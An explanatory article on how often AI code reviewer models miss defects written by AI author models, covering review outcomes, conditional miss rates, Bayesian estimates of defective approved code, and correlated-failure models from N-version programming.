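# Measuring whether AI code reviewers miss the errors that AI authors make

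## How AI models write and review the same code

In code review, a second reader checks a change to a program before it goes into use. On GitHub, a website that hosts a large share of the world's public software, reviewers check code through a *pull request*, a proposal to add a set of edits to a project's shared code. The pull request shows the edits line by line, usually with a short description of their purpose, and automated tests run on it. A reviewer then comments, asks for changes or approves. After approval, someone merges the pull request, and the edits become part of the code that everyone else on the project builds on.

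AI models now both write and review code. A coding agent, an AI model that can edit files and run commands on its own, makes the change and opens the pull request. Another agent reads the edits and either approves them or sends them back with a list of suspected problems. The *author model* is the AI model that wrote the code, and the *reviewer model* is the one that approves or flags it, though the two can be the same model.

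*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) is an insider account of such a workflow. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude, the company's line of models, writes about 90 percent of its code. Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the edits in a separate session. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A separate review checks for security problems, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then rates the risk of the change and decides whether it needs approval from two people, one person or nobody, although some parts of the code always require a person's approval.

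Companies work this way mainly because of the volume of code. Udmalpet, Xia and colleagues (2026) reported that at Meta, lines of code per human-submitted change grew by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for over 80% of that growth. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed promptly fell. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which automatically approves low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model.

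The idea has since spread beyond Meta. The maintainers of PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, announced in a May 2026 playbook that they would build their own version. PyTorch (2026) limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files, because the system depends on trust in the author. The author here is the person who submits the change, even when an AI model wrote it. By November the PyTorch version was in use under the name GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) described a product in which Claude reviews pull requests, fixes them and approves those that a team's policy allows. In such systems, the AI model's review may be the last one before a change merges.

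### The four outcomes of a review

A *defect* is a property of code that makes it violate its requirement. A shop's program has a defect if it should refund a customer once but refunds twice when the customer clicks the button twice, however tidy the code looks. Clumsy code that does what it should has no defect. The *oracle* is the method used to determine whether the code is correct, such as a hidden test suite or a simulator. Comparing the oracle's verdict with the reviewer's gives four possible outcomes.

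| | Reviewer model flags the code | Reviewer model approves the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Code contains a defect** | Caught defect | Miss (also called false acceptance) |
| **Code is correct** | False rejection | Correct pass |

False rejections are easier to notice than misses. After a false rejection, the author model or a person looks at the complaint and may well find it baseless. After a miss, nobody has a reason to look again, so the defect surfaces later, perhaps when a customer runs into it, or never. An organization that only watches its reviewer work will therefore learn a good deal about false rejections but very little about misses.

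An evaluation also needs to count both misses and false rejections, because a useless reviewer can do perfectly on either one alone. A reviewer can avoid all misses by flagging every pull request, or avoid all false rejections by approving every one.

Real pull requests are more complicated than the table. If one contains three defects and the reviewer finds only one, counting by pull request gives one catch, because the change goes back to its author, while counting by defect gives one catch and two misses. A reviewer can also object to a harmless detail in a defective change and miss the defect. Counting only verdicts would treat that as a catch too.

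### Which model reviews, and what it can see

In *same-model review*, a model reviews its own code. In *same-family review*, the reviewer is a different model from the same developer and model line, as when Claude Sonnet reviews code that Claude Opus wrote. In *cross-family review*, the reviewer comes from another line, as when an OpenAI model reviews Claude's code. The pairing matters because a reviewer is useful only where the author made an error, and models with a common origin may make errors in the same places rather than independently.

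For any pairing of author and reviewer, the reviewer can be shown more or less of the author's session. In *fresh-context review*, the reviewer works in a new session that omits the conversation in which the author model wrote the code. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) defines a strict version in which the reviewer receives the finished work and a standard review prompt, without the instructions, intermediate reasoning or anything else from the session that produced the work. A model still in the original session tends to defend its earlier choices, and the hope is that a model without that history will judge the code as it stands.

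Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 as both author and reviewer, on 30 pieces of work (Python functions, technical documents and presentation scripts) with five deliberately inserted errors in each. The score was F1, which combines the share of the errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, a gap that remained when Song averaged three runs. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the fresh session. Song had reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over the single review in the first version of the paper, but withdrew that claim in the revised version because the advantage came from the first run alone and Song could not verify the records of one of the other runs.

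Starting a fresh session takes little effort, and it seems a better way to get a second review than asking again in the same conversation. The low scores are at least as striking as the differences between them. The fresh reviewer found 27.1% of the inserted errors on average, and the single same-session reviewer found 28.3%. The scoring rule matched each finding to an error by location and wording, so it may have counted some correct findings as misses, but it would have to be very inaccurate to explain most of the misses.

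A reviewer that starts without the author's conversation can also lack requirements stated only there. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), which studies design documents rather than code, opens with a developer who asks for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds. The written design specifies five minutes. A reviewer can read that design closely and still endorse it, because the 60-second limit appears only in the conversation. A reviewer can notice some other defects without the conversation. If a design includes event logging but omits the decision to disable disk writes during tests, a newcomer might still ask how the tests avoid writing to disk. Code reviewers can also miss defects for lack of context, because a defect is a violation of a requirement, and a reviewer who doesn't know the requirement can't check the code against it.

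### How often AI reviews AI

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted public pull requests that AI products both wrote and reviewed, using records of GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. They identified each product by a signature, either fixed text in the pull request, such as a line that credits Claude as co-author, or an account that only the vendor controls. They did not accept the names that agents give to branches (the working copies that hold the edits) as sufficient evidence, since any user can choose such a name. Requiring a signature removed 38% of the candidate pull requests, nearly all because a branch name was the only evidence, so the counts are lower bounds.

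Of the 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests that remained, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review by an AI product. The reviewer was the same product as the author in 208,145 of these and a different product in 45,269. Both figures include the 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review. Nearly all of the reviewed pull requests are recent. The two groups together had fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 80,000 in the third.

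Reviews by GitHub's agent, Copilot, of its own pull requests account for 166,442 of the 208,145 cases in the same-product group. OpenAI's Codex reviewed 54.1% of its own pull requests that had an AI review, while Claude Code reviewed only 10 of the 2,052 Claude Code pull requests that had one. The Claude Code figure is probably a poor measure of how often Claude checks Claude's work, because the kind of review Wang described runs before the pull request exists and doesn't appear in GitHub's public records.

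A more serious caveat is that one product may run several models and two products may share one, as Selvanayagam and Ghaleb pointed out, and public records seldom show which model did the work. Copilot may review a Copilot pull request with a model from a different family than the one that wrote it, while a rival product may review it with the same model. The 208,145 figure therefore counts cases where a product reviewed its own output, and nobody can work out from it how many were same-model reviews.

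Because the data contain only AI reviews, they also don't show how many of these pull requests a person read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that among agent-written pull requests in popular repositories with any recorded review, 58.77% had reviews only from agents and 10.14% only from people. The 58.77% figure is much higher than 8.8% partly because it is a share of reviewed pull requests, not of all pull requests. Some human reading is missing from these numbers too, because a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment.

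The evidence from inside companies comes from surveys. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders. In the survey, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an obvious interest in this finding. The 47% figure also doesn't show how much of the code goes through such a review, or whether anything else checks it. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, although 58% said they understand the intent of that code but not every detail.

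### Why comment counts do not reveal misses

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared the average number of review comments per pull request for the four products with enough self-reviews and reviews involving another product. Three of the four averaged more comments in self-reviews, whereas one might expect fewer if models went easy on their own work.

| Reviewing product | Comments per pull request from other products | Comments per pull request from the same product | Difference |
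|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | +58% |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | about even |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | +65% |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | +64% |

The typical pull request looked much the same in both groups, but a few same-product pull requests with very many comments raised the averages. The comparison also did not adjust for differences in the pull requests' size, programming language and project. The averages therefore don't show that products are strict with themselves.

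Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show whether AI reviewers miss the errors that AI authors make, because nobody knows which defects the code contained. A reviewer that leaves two comments on a pull request could have found the only two defects, missed at least four of six, or made two false alarms or style remarks about code with no defects. Many comments also do not concern defects. When CodeRabbit's reviewer examined pull requests from Claude Code, 35.0% of its comments suggested restructuring code that already worked, compared with 10.5% on pull requests from Copilot. It is impossible to tell from the records whether this difference comes from the code or the reviewer.

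Reverts, in which a team undoes a merged change, come closer to counting misses. Wang reported that between June and September 2026, merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The drop is encouraging for the workflow as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the reviewer model, which works alongside tests, security checks and human approvers. Reverts also leave out errors that nobody has noticed. Many organizations lack even this data. Kerner noted that in the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organizations track defects that escape into production, and 24% said they track no code review metrics.

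Selvanayagam and Ghaleb proposed a controlled test that would put known defects into realistic pull requests and compare how many are found by the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one. Testers would then know which defects were there to find, which they can't learn from records of ordinary reviews. An organization would still need to decide exactly what to measure in such a test before it could count a reviewer model's approval as evidence that the code is correct.

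## The conditional miss rate and what an approval is worth

Three rates determine how much a reviewer model's approval is worth. The *defect rate*, d, is the share of the author model's changes that contain a defect when they reach the reviewer. The *false rejection rate*, f, is the share of the author's correct changes that the reviewer flags. The *conditional miss rate*, m, is the share of the author's defective changes that the reviewer approves. If an author model submits 50 defective changes and the reviewer approves 15 of them, m is 30%.

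The miss rate is conditional because it depends on both the reviewer and the author model. A reviewer that catches nearly all of one author's defects may miss many of another's. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) showed how large this difference can be for a simpler checker, the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. With a much larger set of tests as the oracle, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The tests were the same for both models, so the difference came from the programs. Iyengar concluded that a checker needs to be measured again whenever the author model changes. A reviewer model may well have the same trouble with a stronger author's errors.

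The miss rate also depends on the reviewer's settings. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude models review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a Python web framework. All the patches passed the tests of a public benchmark, but 55 were counted as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 approved 67% of the wrong patches at the low effort setting and 45% at the high one. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved 78% at low effort and 51% at high. A miss rate reported for "Claude Opus 5.5" is therefore incomplete unless the report also gives the effort setting, prompt and list of tools.

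These percentages are averages over many author agents, so they aren't conditional miss rates for any one of them. They may also be too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behavior that the failing test checked. If it didn't, the reviewer could have been right to approve.

The defective changes used to estimate m should resemble the ones the reviewer will see. If tests run before the review, the reviewer mostly sees defects that the tests let through. A team that measures m on untested code will include defects that the tests would have stopped. Those are probably easier to spot, so the estimate will be too low.

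### Scores that look like a miss rate

Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, does not separate misses from false rejections. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models judge 228 modules of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and half of the modules were buggy. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking each missed 2.6% of the buggy modules, but their accuracies were 71.9% and 97.4% because GPT-4.1 mini rejected 53.5% of the correct modules and Haiku rejected 1.8%.

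Accuracy also depends on what share of the test changes are defective. Suppose 10% of changes contain a defect. A reviewer that misses 30% of the defective changes and rejects 10% of the correct ones gives the right verdict 88% of the time. A reviewer that approves everything is right 90% of the time, so an organization that chose by accuracy would pick it even though it never finds a defect.

Recall on a public benchmark is the share of the benchmark's known problems that a reviewer finds. Subtracting it from 100% gives the miss rate for those problems only. The problems in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) are ones that human reviewers raised, and a tool gets credit when a coding agent uses its comments to revise the patch and the revised patch passes the matching tests. The score therefore depends partly on the coding agent and on which problems the human reviewers noticed. *CR-Bench-v2*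 (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses 174 defects that past pull requests introduced into open-source Python projects, after a language model filtered out those it classified as impossible to detect from the code. Neither collection is a sample of the errors that a particular author model makes today.

The rate of useful comments is even less like a miss rate. Pereira and colleagues counted a comment as useful if it identified the known defect or made some other valid suggestion. By that standard, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The usefulness rate is a share of the comments a reviewer made, so defects it never mentioned don't affect the rate. Nor do they affect precision as *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports it, which is the share of a tool's comments that match a known issue. This measure is easy to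 confuse with the precision of approvals, which is the share of approved changes that are correct.

### The probability that approved code is defective

Suppose an author model with a defect rate of 10% writes 1,000 changes, and the reviewer has a false rejection rate of 10% and a conditional miss rate of 30%. The reviewer approves 30 of the 100 defective changes and 810 of the 900 correct ones. Defective changes therefore make up 30 of its 840 approvals, or 3.6%.

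The same calculation with symbols is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. A change is both defective and approved with probability d·m, and both correct and approved with probability (1 − d)(1 − f). Hence:

P(defective, given approval) = d·m / (d·m + (1 − d)(1 − f))

With d and f fixed at 10%, the result depends heavily on m:

| Conditional miss rate | Defective changes approved | Correct changes approved | Share of approved changes that are defective |
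|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| 60% | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10.0% |

In the last row, the reviewer approves defective and correct changes equally often, so its approval carries no information and the probability of a defect stays at 10%. The *assurance* an approval gives is the drop from d to the figure in the last column, which is 6.4 percentage points when the miss rate is 30%.

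A benchmark with easy defects could lead a team to expect the results in the first row when its own pair of models belongs in the third. The share of defective code among the approved changes would then be more than five times what the team expected. Mahmud's results show that this risk is real. The reviewers missed small mechanical edits, such as a swapped operator, about a third as often as they missed real bugs in the same hardware designs.

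The probability that an approved patch is wrong depends as much on the defect rate of incoming patches as on the reviewer. Shen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, as in the benchmark's records for Django, 8.8% of those that Opus approves are wrong. If half of the incoming patches are wrong, 32.5% of the approved ones are. Even with the same reviewer and miss rate, an organization can't reuse another team's probability unless its author model produces defects about as often.

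### Why the miss rate needs the false rejection rate beside it

A reviewer that flags every change misses no defects, but it also approves nothing, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and the worth of an approval is undefined.

Such reviewers occur in practice. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write programs that check whether a solution to a task is valid. For a banking task, one agent wrote a checker whose list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query that the task allowed. The checker rejected all nine correct solutions that the testers tried. In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed, at least 87.9% of each model's false rejections came from checkers that accepted nothing for their task, and those checkers would have received a perfect score on a test that used only wrong solutions.

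To fix this, they added the share of correct solutions accepted to the share of wrong solutions rejected, and subtracted 100%. In our notation, this is 1 − m − f. It is zero for a reviewer that always gives the same verdict, and 0.6 for the reviewer in the running example. An approval lowers the probability of a defect only when this number is positive.

Even so, one combined number can't replace the two rates. A reviewer with m = 10% and f = 30% also scores 0.6, but only 1.6% of the changes it approves are defective, compared with 3.6% in the running example. However, it sends back 270 correct changes per 1,000 reviewed, instead of 90. Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm it does to reject a correct change compared with approving a defective one.

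The false rejection rate affects the worth of an approval as well as the workload. If f in the running example rises from 10% to 50% while m stays at 30%, the reviewer approves only 450 correct changes and the same 30 defective ones, so the defective share of approvals rises to 6.3%.

### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, introduced a measure called *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted work that is correct minus the author model's accuracy without review. In the running example, 810 of the 840 approved changes are correct, or 96.4%, and the author model's accuracy is 90%, so the gain is about 6.4 percentage points. With a miss rate of 10% the gain would be 8.8 points, and with 60% it would be 3.1.

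The verifier gain of 6.4 points matches the assurance calculated above, because the share of correct code rises by as much as the share of defective code falls. Assurance applies to a code change that the reviewer has approved, whatever happens to the rejected ones. Because verifier gain measures the improvement in the work that the two models deliver together, it also assumes that the author keeps retrying a rejected task until the reviewer accepts an attempt.

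Review can reduce the amount of correct work if rejected changes aren't retried. If the team in the running example dropped every rejected change, 81% of its tasks would end in correct, approved code, down from 90% correct without review. Iyengar's paper gives a formula for the share after N independent attempts at equally hard tasks. In this example, the share is 96.4% × (1 − 0.16^N), where 0.16 is the probability that the reviewer rejects an attempt. It rises to 94.0% with two attempts and 96.0% with three. Iyengar also found the loss in data from a coding agent working on real GitHub issues. With one attempt per issue and no fallback, filtering the patches through a language model cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

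Lu and colleagues checked their measure, verifier gain, by letting models retry up to ten times and keeping the last attempt if the reviewer accepted none. The predicted gains tracked the measured ones more closely with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to compare pairs of models, though the tasks were puzzles, mathematics and knowledge questions, not code.

The calculation can still be badly wrong if failures concentrate in a few tasks. Suppose the author model has a 10% defect rate because it always gets one task in ten wrong and the rest right. A reviewer that misses 30% of defective attempts will eventually approve one for each task the model gets wrong. One task in ten then ends in defective code, as it would without a reviewer, so the true gain is zero. Yet the first round of reviews would produce the same rates as the running example, and the calculation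 would give a gain of 6.4 points. Iyengar therefore calculates the limit for each task separately and then averages, rather than pooling rates over all tasks.

### Several defects in one change, and defects of unequal weight

So far m has been the miss rate per defective change, not per defect. The two rates can differ widely when a change has several defects. Suppose a reviewer misses each defect with probability 50%, independently of the others. It approves half of the changes that have one defect, but only 12.5% of those that have three, since it would have to miss all three. An author model that puts more defects in each change would therefore lower m, even though the reviewer is no better at catching each defect.

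The change-level rate also leaves out defects that remain after the author repairs only what the reviewer flagged, which the reviewer then has to find in the next round. The example's assumption that misses are independent may also be unrealistic, since a reviewer that lacks information about a requirement is likely to miss every defect that violates it. An organization should count changes if it wants to know whether the reviewer blocks bad changes, and defects if it wants to know how many errors reach its users.

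Benchmarks with one known defect per change have a related problem. In the study by Pereira and colleagues, when a reviewer reported a different real defect, the scoring counted the report as a valid suggestion and the known defect as missed. In an ordinary workflow, that report might have stopped the change from merging. The detection rate therefore measures how often the reviewer finds a particular defect, and the reviewer might block more of the changes than the rate suggests.

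Defects also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose 10 of the 100 defective changes in the running example could corrupt customers' data, and the other 90 would misplace text on a page. Two reviewers might each miss 30 defective changes, but the first might miss only one of the data-corrupting changes while the second misses nine. Both have an m of 30%, although the second reviewer is clearly worse.

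Some evidence suggests that severity affects detection. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium ones when it could revise its own review. GPT-5-mini showed a similar difference, but two open-weight models showed no clear one. A language model assigned the severity labels, so they may not match what a given organization considers serious. Still, a single average would have hidden that GPT-5.2 missed more than half of the defects in the most serious group. Reporting a separate miss rate for each severity level avoids this, but each estimate then rests on fewer defects.

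### When the reviewer edits the code

Some reviewer models rewrite the code they review, which can repair a defective change or break a correct one. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, call the first outcome a *fix* and the second a *regression*, and count them separately because the pass rate of the final code shows only the difference between them. A reviewer that makes 5 fixes and no regressions raises the number of correct programs by 5, and so does one that makes 30 fixes and 25 regressions. The second reviewer is much more dangerous to leave unattended, but it might be more valuable if good tests could catch its regressions.

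The formula for approved code no longer applies once the reviewer edits the code. Defects in the final code can then come from misses, failed repairs and regressions, but m measures only the misses.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) measured what such edits do to short Python and Java programs. When the six reviewer models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their reviews included an edit that passed the task's tests. When they rejected a program labeled correct, 17.5% of the edits failed the tests or didn't run. Some of those programs later turned out to be defective, and excluding them raised the share to 28.9%.

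Farrag estimated that for every 100 programs of which 10 are buggy, this kind of review would produce about 9.2 working fixes. The reviewers wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct programs, or about 5 of the remaining 90. Merging every proposed edit unread would break roughly 1.5 of those, far fewer than the number of programs fixed. With only 1 buggy program in 100, however, the same rates would give about 0.9 fixes and 1.7 regressions, so the reviewer would do more harm than good. The exact break-even point is uncertain, because the 28.9% breakage rate is based on just 121 edits and a team would quickly notice an edit that doesn't run. Still, it is clear enough that merging edits unread becomes less worthwhile as the author model improves, because there are fewer defects to repair and more correct code to break.

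## What independence of errors means, and why hard tasks break it

The *escape rate* is the share of tasks that end in approved but defective code. It equals the author model's defect rate times the conditional miss rate, which is the share of the author's defective code that the reviewer model approves. Suppose the author gets 6.8% of its tasks wrong, and the reviewer misses 15% of the defects in a benchmark. Multiplying the two gives an escape rate of 1.0%, but the reviewer may miss a different share of this author's defects than of the benchmark's. The multiplication is safe only if the author's errors and the reviewer's misses are independent, and "independent" can mean at least three things here.

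### Three senses of independence

*Overall independence* means that the reviewer's misses are unrelated to which tasks the author fails. On average, the reviewer would then spot defects in those tasks as easily as defects elsewhere.

*Independence at fixed difficulty* is a weaker claim. It allows some tasks to be hard for both models, but on any one task, the author's failure doesn't help predict what the reviewer will do. Suppose the reviewer misses 60% of the bugs that testers plant in correct solutions to a date-handling task. If independence at fixed difficulty holds, the reviewer also misses 60% of the author's defects on that task. It would not hold if the planted bugs were typing errors but the author's defects came from misreading a sentence in the task that the reviewer also tends to misread.

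*Author neutrality* means that the reviewer misses this author's defects no more often than comparable defects by other authors. It can hold even in the case of the misread sentence, if every author model misreads it and the reviewer misses the resulting defect whoever made it. A model that misses its own defects more often than comparable defects by others is not neutral, and the difference between the two miss rates is its *own-error excess*.

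| Practical question | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Can we multiply the author's defect rate by the reviewer's average miss rate on a benchmark? | Overall independence |
| Can we measure the two models separately on easy and hard tasks, multiply within each group and add the results? | Independence at fixed difficulty |
| Can we estimate the miss rate for our author from comparable defects that other models made? | Author neutrality |
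| How often does our reviewer miss our author's defects? | None of these, if we test the reviewer on the author's own defects |

The last row is the safest option, but it requires a good supply of the author's real defects. An organization that uses figures from elsewhere must rely on one of the assumptions. If a high miss rate comes from the reviewer's particular weakness for its own errors, replacing the reviewer should help, but a reviewer from another family may miss just as much if the cause is that some tasks are hard for every model.

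### The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models

The mathematics of shared failures comes from *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Engineers had long used redundant hardware this way, and they hoped that separately written programs would also fail independently, so that two would rarely be wrong at once.

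Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate development does not guarantee this. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program would give a wrong output. If two programmers drawn at random never communicate, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². This is independence at fixed difficulty, and the model assumes it from the start. Averaging over all inputs gives:

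P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. The first term is the product rule's prediction. The variance is zero if practically every input is equally hard, and positive otherwise. When it is positive, two programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

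Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If each condition applies half the time, each coin lands tails half the time, so the product rule gives 25% for two tails. The right answer is 26%, the average of 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and 36% (0.6 × 0.6).

The product rule's error can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and only 10% of programs fail on the worst ones. A single program fails with probability 0.0002. By the product rule, two programs would fail together on about 4 inputs in 100 million. Including the variance raises this to about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times as many. A voting system would need 17 versions, instead of the five that the product rule suggests, to fail less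 than once in a billion inputs. Eckhardt and Lee therefore warned against treating a low rate of shared failure as a sign of independence.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people develop with different methods. Each method, A and B, then has its own failure function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

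The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. It is negative if A tends to do well where B does badly. Programs with negative covariance fail together less often than independent ones would, so it is possible to do better than independence.

In practice, it is hard to put numbers into these formulas. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the Eckhardt–Lee model as essentially conceptual because its results depend on a variance that is difficult to estimate.

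### From two programs to an author and a reviewer

In code review, only one of the two models writes the program. Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, use the word "asymmetric" for systems in which a primary part does the computation, and an author with a reviewer fits that description better than a set of programs that vote. The Littlewood–Miller formula still applies after a change of meaning. Let x be a task rather than an input, let θ(x) be the probability that the author's code for it has a defect, and let μ(x) be the probability that the reviewer would miss that defect. If independence at fixed difficulty holds, then:

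Escape rate = E[θμ] = E[θ]·E[μ] + Cov(θ, μ)

*Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), applies a closely related model to several ways of searching one program for faults. They found that the combined effect depends on how good each technique is and on how the techniques are related to each other.

The 6.8% and 15% at the start of this section could come from the following 10,000 tasks, of which 90% are easy and 10% are hard:

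| | Tasks | Author fails (θ) | Reviewer misses (μ) | Defects | Missed defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 2% | 10% | 180 | 18 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 500 | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 6.8% | 15% | 680 | 318 |

The product rule predicts that 15% of the 680 defects, or 102, will escape. Because 318 actually escape, the escape rate is 3.2% instead of 1.0%, and the conditional miss rate is 47% (318/680) instead of 15%.

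The 15% is an average over tasks, and only a tenth of the tasks are hard, but those tasks contain 500 of the 680 defects, or 74%. The conditional miss rate is an average of μ that weights each task in proportion to how often the author fails it. A benchmark with one planted bug per task would weight all tasks equally and give 15%, even if its tasks were a perfect sample of the organization's work.

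If the reviewer also rejects 10% of correct code, 3.7% of the approved changes will be defective, while the product rule gives 1.2%. This can happen even if the two models come from rival companies and learned from entirely different data, as long as both find the same tasks hard. A conditional miss rate of 47%, compared with a benchmark figure of 15%, is therefore no evidence of a shared blind spot.

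In the same example, suppose a new version of the author model never fails an easy task but does no better on the hard ones. The number of defects falls from 680 to 500, but the same reviewer misses only 18 fewer, so the conditional miss rate rises from 47% to 60%. This may partly explain why, in Iyengar's data, a much larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of Vicuna's passed the same tests.

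Negative covariance would help the organization. A reviewer that misses 20% of defects in easy tasks but only 5% in hard ones has an average miss rate of 18.5%, so it would score worse than the first reviewer on the benchmark with one bug per task. But it would be far better at reviewing this author's code, where it would miss 61 of the 680 defects, or 9%.

Adding reviewers helps less than the product rule predicts. Suppose three reviewers all have the rates in the table and their misses are independent at fixed difficulty. If any one of them can block a change, about 108 defects escape, whereas multiplying the averages gives two. False rejections also rise under this rule, from 10% to as much as 27% if the reviewers make them independently. If it takes a majority to block a change, 329 defects escape, more than the 318 that escape with one reviewer. This is because each reviewer is more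 likely to miss a defect than to catch it on the hard tasks, so the majority usually misses it too. Eckhardt and Lee found the same problem with voting programs. On inputs that more than half of the programmers would get wrong, extra versions make the vote less reliable.

### Experiments in which many authors wrote the same program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and counted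 a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI authors in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five agent products such as Claude Code and Codex, and asked each model for one version in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

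| | Human programmers | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under overall independence | about 126 | 115 |

(The figure of 126 follows from the test statistic that Knight and Leveson reported.) Both groups of programs were very reliable, and in both, versions failed together more often than chance can explain. However, this only rules out overall independence. The expected numbers of joint failures come from each version's average failure rate, as if every test were equally hard, and the Eckhardt–Lee model shows that varying difficulty alone can produce more joint failures than expected.

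The agents' 3.7-fold excess is not really comparable to the students' tenfold excess, because roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences come from pairing the one very bad version with the others. When Ron and colleagues analyzed each programming language separately, the excess ranged from 17.5 times in Python to 155 times in Pascal.

Some students made the same mistakes. Several checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification. The student with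 the most experience in this kind of programming made several of the same errors as others.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One explanation they considered is that compilers and tests remove the errors unique to one program and leave the common misconceptions. If that is right, AI reviewers are left with the errors they are more likely to share with the author, because they usually see code after it has passed its tests.

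One geometry error dominated among the agents. It mainly affected two of the program's 15 conditions, which both check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. Several agents made this error, and it appeared in all three languages. Of the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 121 failed exactly the same tests, including 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages.

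Ron and colleagues traced most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but their analysis of the faults suggests that difficulty caused more of the failures than ambiguity did. They found real ambiguity in only two other conditions, where the specification didn't say how to measure an angle and the choice mattered because of rounding. A clearer specification would help with those two conditions, but it would not necessarily help a model that has the wrong idea about circles, whether that model is writing the code or reviewing it.

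### What redundancy still achieves

Extra versions can still help when some failures are shared. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions.

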